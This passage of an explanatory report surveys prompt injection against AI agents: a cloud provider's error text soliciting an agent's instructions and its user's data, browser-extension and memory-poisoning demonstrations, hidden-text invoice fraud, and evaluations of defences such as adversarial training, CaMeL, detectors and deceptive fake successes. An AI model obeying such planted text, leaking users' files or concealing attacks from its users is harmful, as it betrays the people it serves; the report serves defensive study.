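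Alibaba Cloud also promised that it would take such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will ...", in The Hacker News' translation. The second promise is more useful to customers because they can check it, while the first depends on what the company regards as conclusive evidence. According to Cornelißen, the company has issued no security notice and has not confirmed that it has made the change.

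The company had some reason to worry about automated abuse. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* that researchers had tracked more than 2,600 attempts by AI agents against Amap, Alibaba's map service, from infrastructure linked to Tencent, a rival. But those attempts targeted a different service, and they don't explain why a paying customer's query about his own servers should set off the same alarm.

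Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but that also doesn't fit all of the developer's tests, because a single request was enough to bring the text back. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left a trace tied to his set-up. That would also explain why the other forum user saw nothing. Because the text appeared even without an access key, the trace would probably be tied to his internet address or something similar, not to his account.

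James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger had already encountered the same text while using an AI tool to test a website whose owner had invited researchers to look for flaws. The site sent the text to his tool, and he published it about 40 minutes before ZengLeiPro's requests began to fail. Nobody has confirmed a connection. A large company is unlikely to copy a stranger's text into its defences that quickly, so a common origin is more likely, perhaps a shared supplier or a site that Alibaba runs. In either case, the practice may extend beyond one company's treatment of one customer.

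### Whether self-defence can be misdirection

Alibaba Cloud says it sent the text deliberately, and it wrote the text for a working agent. This meets two of the three conditions for misdirection. The third requires the system's output or decision to move towards what the sender wants, and no agent is known to have been influenced in this way. The case is best described as attempted misdirection.

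The company wanted information, and NIST would class obtaining it this way as a privacy compromise. But the agent could hand over that information only by abandoning its task, reading its user's files and sending the contents to someone else. This would therefore also be misdirection, as it is when an email assistant forwards private messages.

It is harder to say whether a company protecting its own servers is an adversary. A service may refuse a request, slow it down, or ask visitors to identify themselves first. Websites commonly do this with login pages and CAPTCHAs, and people don't generally call this an attack. Alibaba Cloud would have been within its rights to return a plain error asking the customer to contact support, even if it had picked the wrong customer.

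A person who reaches a login page can see the request and refuse it. Alibaba Cloud instead sent its request to the customer's software, which had access to files the company couldn't reach and might have responded without notifying anyone. Cornelißen therefore objects that the user never agreed and can't check what happens to the data. Under the definition, an adversary need only want something from the system that its operator doesn't, so a supplier with an understandable motive can qualify.

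The amount of data requested also weakens the defence. The company could tell from any answer that a language model was reading its error messages, which would help it separate agents from simple scripts. It wouldn't need an email address or the agent's full instructions for that. A determined abuser would probably tell the agent to ignore such requests or lie, so the fullest answers would come from honest customers whose agents comply. Alibaba makes language models that compete with those it asked about, and a rival's working instructions have commercial value, but nothing published shows that the company wanted them for that reason.

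Some of Alibaba Cloud's own guidance makes the episode more awkward. Its *OpenClaw integration guide* warns users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, about prompt injection and says that a model's own abilities are a poor defence against it. The company has a commercial interest, since the guide recommends its protective software, but the warning is sound. Another help page, *AI Mode*, describes a setting that makes error messages state the cause of a failure and the next step. The developer's version of the tool was too old to have this setting. The setting is sensible, but it depends on agents trusting the company's error messages.

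### Four demonstrations in July 2026

The Alibaba Cloud text went to a real customer, but most public knowledge of attacks on agents comes from researchers who attack a product to show that it can be done. Four teams published such work within about ten days in July, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets the Claude model act on web pages for the user. The security company Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had set Claude to act without asking, because Claude then reads the data silently.

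In this attack, Claude follows Anthropic's own instructions, and the flaw is in the software that decides when to give them. The attack needs no hostile text, so it would work even on a model that had learned to ignore every planted sentence. The flaw is another example of the confused deputy problem. Constantin writes that none of the four findings is a lone bug, but this one looks fairly close to an ordinary bug, since browsers let a program check whether a click came from a person or from another program.

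The attacker also needs the user to have installed a malicious extension, as in the Asan experiment with medical chatbots. An extension with permission to read every page could probably open the user's email without Claude. Manifold's result matters more for extensions with few permissions, which a careful user might accept as harmless, because they could use Claude to reach what the browser would otherwise block.

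Another July finding concerned poisoned memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker gets a false entry into those notes, the agent may act on it days later, when the page it came from is long gone and the user has no reason to connect that page to what the agent does. Doctronic's stored note with the false dose was a mild example.

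Another demonstration later in July targeted a ChatGPT product for building office agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents there. These agents would work for the attacker from the start, so the attacker wouldn't need to redirect an existing agent during a task. That makes the attack a marginal case of misdirection.

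Demonstrations like these show that a particular version of a product has a weakness, but not how many people attackers have harmed. A severity rating such as Manifold's estimates how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is.

### Evidence of criminal use

Reports of criminal activity began at about the same time. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such payments are hard to reverse, so an agent with access to a wallet is an obvious target. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. This suggests that they expect to use the attacks more than once, but toolmakers can also make money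 by selling to other criminals, whether or not the tools work.

The most detailed case is an invoice fraud that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails to financial controllers, who approve company payments. To deceive the controllers, the senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the targeted companies and attached invoices for around $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. They also invented an earlier email exchange and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained text hidden from human readers and aimed at any AI agent that summarised the email or acted on it.

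Adding hidden text takes a fraudster almost no effort, and the email still works on people who have no agent, so the presence of hidden text is weak evidence that it works on agents. Spammers have always included tricks that fail most of the time. The campaign does show that at least one group of criminals thinks enough companies now let software read their email to make hidden text worth adding.

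The agent could do harm without paying the invoice itself. If it described the message as a routine bill from a known supplier, a controller who relied on the summary would lose the chance to notice an odd address or an implausible discount. Doctronic's notes to physicians raised the same problem.

Planted instructions still seem to be rare on the open web. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million responses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text aimed at AI agents. Headers are technical information that a server sends with a page and that visitors don't normally see. Andrews found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed agents, of which only 30 were attempting an injection. Signals Corps, the company that published the work, also read the guidance files that 113,457 sites provide for language models and found two injection attempts.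 The company sells protection for agents, so it had no reason to understate the numbers.

These counts could still miss a lot. They leave out the pages' visible and hidden text, where Zscaler's examples were, and they can't include email. A site can also send one answer to an archive's crawler and another to an agent. Alibaba Cloud's servers sent their text only to requests that carried the official tool's exact label, so a crawler would have received an ordinary error. An attacker also doesn't need many pages, because one message to the right financial controller can earn more than a thousand pages that are never opened by an agent able to spend money.

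The best public evidence that such attacks often fail comes from an open challenge. The developer Fernando Irarrázaval set up an email assistant called Fiu, using OpenClaw and the model Claude Opus 4.6, and invited anyone to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some quite sophisticated, and that the secret never leaked. Fiu's only special protection was a short set of rules against obeying emails. Irarrázaval partly credits Anthropic's training of the model, and became less worried about prompt injection after the challenge.

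None of the 6,000 emails caused a leak, but they weren't independent attempts. Many arrived close together and used similar ideas. Fiu also read them in batches at first, so an obvious attack made it suspicious of the emails that followed. By about the 500th email, it had noted that it was probably part of a security exercise. The result therefore doesn't establish a success rate below about one in 2,000, as it would if the emails had been independent attempts of equal quality. An agent in an ordinary office gets hundreds of honest messages for each hostile one, so it has much less reason to be on guard.

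Fiu also had orders not to reply to anyone. A successful attacker had to overcome that order as well as the rule about the secret, with almost no feedback to help improve the next attempt. The goal was also unusually blatant, since few legitimate emails ask for a file of passwords. The challenge didn't test requests much closer to the assistant's normal work, such as describing an invoice as routine.

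None of the 6,000 emails misdirected the assistant or got the secret, but processing them cost Irarrázaval more than $500. Google also suspended Fiu's account because the traffic looked like fraud, which made the assistant unavailable for three days.

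## How well the protections work

Irarrázaval's assistant kept its secret through 6,000 hostile emails, which he credited partly to the model's training. Developers can train almost any AI model to resist attacks. They can also limit what a misled system can do, or mislead the attacker. These protections apply more widely than a car's memory of signs, a combination of sensors, a doctor's own look at a scan or a check against verified medical facts. Each has a drawback, usually that the system does less useful work.

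### Training a model on attacks

Developers red-team a model by attacking it themselves, then train it on the attacks that succeed until those attacks stop working. This retraining is called adversarial training. Because people write attacks slowly, developers often train a second language model to write them. They reward it each time the target model follows a planted instruction, so its attacks succeed more often as training continues.

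*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks is better for training. It ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

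The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on each collection. One method trained the copy to imitate how the original model behaved without an attack. The other, reinforcement learning, rewarded the copy for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The test used 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attacks not used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

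| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three are one or two tasks each. Even the large gap would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but weak evidence that it makes the agent less safe.

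The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either of them weaker than an untrained agent. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates come from known weak spots, so an agent would probably do better on ordinary work.

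He et al. think the generators repeat themselves. A generator earns the same reward for reusing a trick as for finding a new one, so it applies whatever works to task after task. Both generators have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but neither checks whether the underlying trick is new. RL-Hammer's creators reported that it could earn its variety bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of the same few tricks may learn to resist only those tricks.

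To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They turned the descriptions into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looked for a small set of basic strategies that could be combined, a few at a time and in varying proportions, to approximate each description. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained attacks of a kind the attack generators hadn't produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

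The team's own generator, which earns extra reward for a strategy not yet on the list, reached about 0.60. Training on its attacks reduced the worst result for Qwen3-4B to 20% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with imitation. The generator had collected 8,299 attacks, more than PISmith, so size alone can't explain PISmith's poor results. But nobody has compared the automated scores with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

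Training can also make an agent less useful. Without any attack, the original Llama model completed 40.2% of 97 ordinary tasks, but only about 16% after imitation training on the two published generators' attacks. An agent can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. Its attack success rate then makes it look more resistant to attacks than it is, because it completes few tasks of any kind, including an attacker's.

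The full method, PIPETTE, largely avoided this loss. It trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and it gives feedback on individual words instead of a single score for the whole attempt. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%. An attacker that revised its text over about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model. Before training, the worst-affected model, GPT-OSS-20B, was hijacked on 92.5%. The attacker was a small model, so a stronger one with more tries might succeed more often.

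### Limiting what a misled system can do

He and colleagues also tested protections that leave the model unchanged. One marks text from outside, and another repeats the user's request after it. Detectors such as PromptGuard and PIGuard discard any document that looks hostile.

CaMeL separates instructions from outside text more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside documents and extracts the facts the plan needs, but it can't use tools. A sentence in an email can therefore supply an amount or a date, but it can't add a step to the plan.

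The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B over five fixed attacks, with PIPETTE for comparison.

| Protection | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Marking outside text | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the request | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
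| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Marking outside text did little because it works only if the model follows the marks. The detectors stopped more attacks, but they threw away whole documents, including the parts the user needed. With PromptGuard, the agent finished only about a quarter of its tasks under attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agent could do so by planting text that the detector would catch.

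When there was no attack, using CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed by only four out of 97, too few to measure the effect precisely. The reduction should depend mainly on the kind of work. A plan written in advance suits "pay the invoice from this supplier" but not "do whatever the client's email asks", because the client's instructions arrive as outside text. The test may also understate CaMeL's usefulness, since a model with 4 billion parameters is probably not very good at writing such plans as programs.

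CaMeL's separation prevents planted text from choosing the agent's actions, but it doesn't stop the agent from using false information in that text, a limit these scores don't measure. If a web page gives a false dose or price, the second model can extract it correctly and the plan will use it. CaMeL therefore protects better against an agent sending private files to a stranger than against one giving its user a wrong answer.

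Narrow permissions work even if the model is completely fooled, but they also remove useful functions. An email assistant that isn't allowed to send anything can't leak private messages, but it can't send the user's replies either. An attack success rate measured on the model alone may not reflect the benefit of narrow permissions at all.

A company can also require a person to confirm serious actions. Deliverance AI, a London company that sells controls for agents to banks, combines both approaches. According to *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), an administrator approves each agent's tools and data, and important steps can require a named person's approval. Its chief executive, Mick McNeil, said "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". This is fairly candid for someone who sells protection, though it also favours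 a product that limits what agents can do. He declined to discuss customers' operations when asked what had triggered an approval or a stop in a real deployment, so the article gives no measure of how well the approvals work.

Approval has to come before an agent acts, because a user who reads only the agent's final message may see nothing wrong afterwards. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers tried to hijack AI agents and hide the attacks from users. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that "no model came out clean".

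The approver also needs to see the actual payee and amount, not the agent's description of them, and to stay attentive. If someone approves 100 actions a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, they will see a hostile action about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Asking for approval only for payments, deletions and messages to strangers would make careful checking more realistic, but any harmful action outside those categories would go through unseen.

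### Misleading the attacker

Many attackers also rely on AI. A program writes and sends an attack, a judge model decides whether the reply looks like a success, and the program uses that verdict to improve its next attempt. A refusal helps the attacker because it is easy to recognise. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) compares refusing with sending a harmless reply that looks like a success. Such a reply also fits the definition of misdirection used here, with the defender as the adversary and the attacker's judge as the system being misled.

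In the probability model, *d* is the chance that the defender's detector misses a harmful reply, *r* is the chance that the attacker's judge recognises a real success, and *f* is the chance that the judge accepts a false one. In the worst case for the defender, every attack would work unless the detector caught it.

If the defender refuses, each attempt gives the attacker a recognised success with probability *d* × *r*, where *d* is the share of harmful replies the detector misses and *r* is the share of successes the judge recognises. The chance of at least one recognised success in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *d* × *r*)ᴺ, which approaches 100% as *N* grows. If *d* is 5% and *r* is 97%, the chance exceeds 99% after 100 attempts.

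If the defender sends false successes, the attacker also collects worthless results. The share of apparent successes that are real is then

*d* × *r* ÷ (*d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *d*)).

If the judge accepts 71% of the false successes, the share of accepted results that are real successes is only 6.7%. An attacker who can check one result by hand therefore succeeds at most 6.7% of the time, however many attempts the program makes. With *K* checks, the limit is 1 − (1 − share)ᴷ.

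A stricter judge accepts fewer fakes but also rejects more real successes. Soosahabi and Namsani estimated this trade-off by combining six judge models under different rules. The table shows their most lenient and strictest rules, with a detector that misses 5%, and the limit as the number of attempts grows.

| Defender's response | Attacker's judge | One result checked | Five results checked |
|---|---|---|---|
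| Refusal | Either | 100% | 100% |
| False success | Lenient | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| False success | Strict | 35.0% | 88.4% |

The method therefore slows attackers and makes them do more work, but it doesn't make the system safe. Its value depends on results taking a lot of effort to check. By the same formula, an attacker who could check 50 results might succeed about 97% of the time, even with the lenient judge.

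The researchers then ran three published attack tools against two chatbots, with 50 harmful requests each. When the defence refused, the tools obtained truly harmful answers to 6% to 20% of the requests. When it gave fake answers that looked like successes, the rate was zero in five of the six pairings of tool and chatbot and 2% in the other. One tool reported success on 43 of the 50 requests against one chatbot, but all 43 answers were fake. When the researchers adapted that tool to expect deception, it obtained two real successes, compared with five against refusals. The defence still seems to have helped, but the counts are too small to measure by how much.

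Despite the paper's title, the experiments tested only jailbreaks and did not involve agents using tools. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that prompt injection, systems with several agents and the effect on ordinary users need further study. Their formula covers only one round of attack, so it doesn't describe how false successes might distort later rounds.

Prompt injection may be a harder case for this defence. Soosahabi and Namsani assume that the attacker can't easily verify every attempt, which is reasonable when the attacker wants a long answer that could be plausible but inaccurate. But a thief who wants an agent to make a payment can check whether the money arrived. They exclude such cases from their model.

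The effect on ordinary users could also be serious, because a detector sometimes flags an innocent question. A patient who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a friendly, plausible and useless answer may act on it. The paper accepts that chatbots may still need clear refusals, and suggests that the method suits systems in which no person reads the reply.

### Why NIST says no method is foolproof

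NIST acknowledged in its 2024 summary that no foolproof protection exists. In the current technical report, Vassilev and colleagues list the field's key challenges as evaluation, theoretical limits on robustness, and trade-offs between the qualities people want from an AI system. The lost usefulness in the agent tests is one such trade-off.

Evaluation is hard because a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to run. He et al. tested SecOPD, another training method, on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Five fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, but an attacker that revised its attempts succeeded on 30% of the 40 harder tasks. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would trust the method far too much.

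Researchers usually publish results from testing defences on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises this practice and shows that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved much less robust on other data and attacks.

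Cryptography has a stronger kind of evidence. For many encryption schemes, mathematicians have proved that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is too hard for any computer. If the experts are right, the proof covers even methods that nobody has invented yet.

No comparable proof exists that a large language model will ignore planted instructions. Such a proof would need an exact definition of a planted instruction, but the same sentence can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another. CaMeL comes closest because ordinary software enforces its rules, but those rules cover only the agent's actions.

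Theory also suggests that some weakness will usually remain. Soosahabi and Namsani cite mathematical work showing that prompts exist which get past a model's safety training. Such prompts may be hard to find, but automated searching makes rare failures matter more. If each try independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 700 tries. A defender can slow the search by limiting tries, but this is harder when the attacker can practise on a similar model elsewhere.

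### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against these attacks in "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some kinds of biometric identification. They also include AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

The main provision, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. If a system keeps learning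 after release, the maker must also address the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but its reference to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" probably covers it. The rule may not cover a patient who plants a false dose in a chatbot's note to a doctor, because the patient has permission to use the service and so might not count as an unauthorised third party.

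The article sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't prescribe a test. A fixed maximum would be hard to justify because the rate depends so heavily on the attacker, but the word "appropriate" leaves makers and assessors a lot of discretion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The Act asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards should eventually supply more detail.

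Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU has postponed the rules. The whole Act was originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU text of the amendment. The final amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates. As of December 2026, no maker has to comply with Article 15 yet.

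Even then, Article 15 won't cover many systems. It will generally apply to a system already on the market only if the maker significantly changes its design, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a drone that hunts for trucks. Cars and aircraft are mainly covered by their own safety laws, which the EU plans to update with corresponding requirements, so protection for traffic sign recognition will depend on the rules for approving vehicles.
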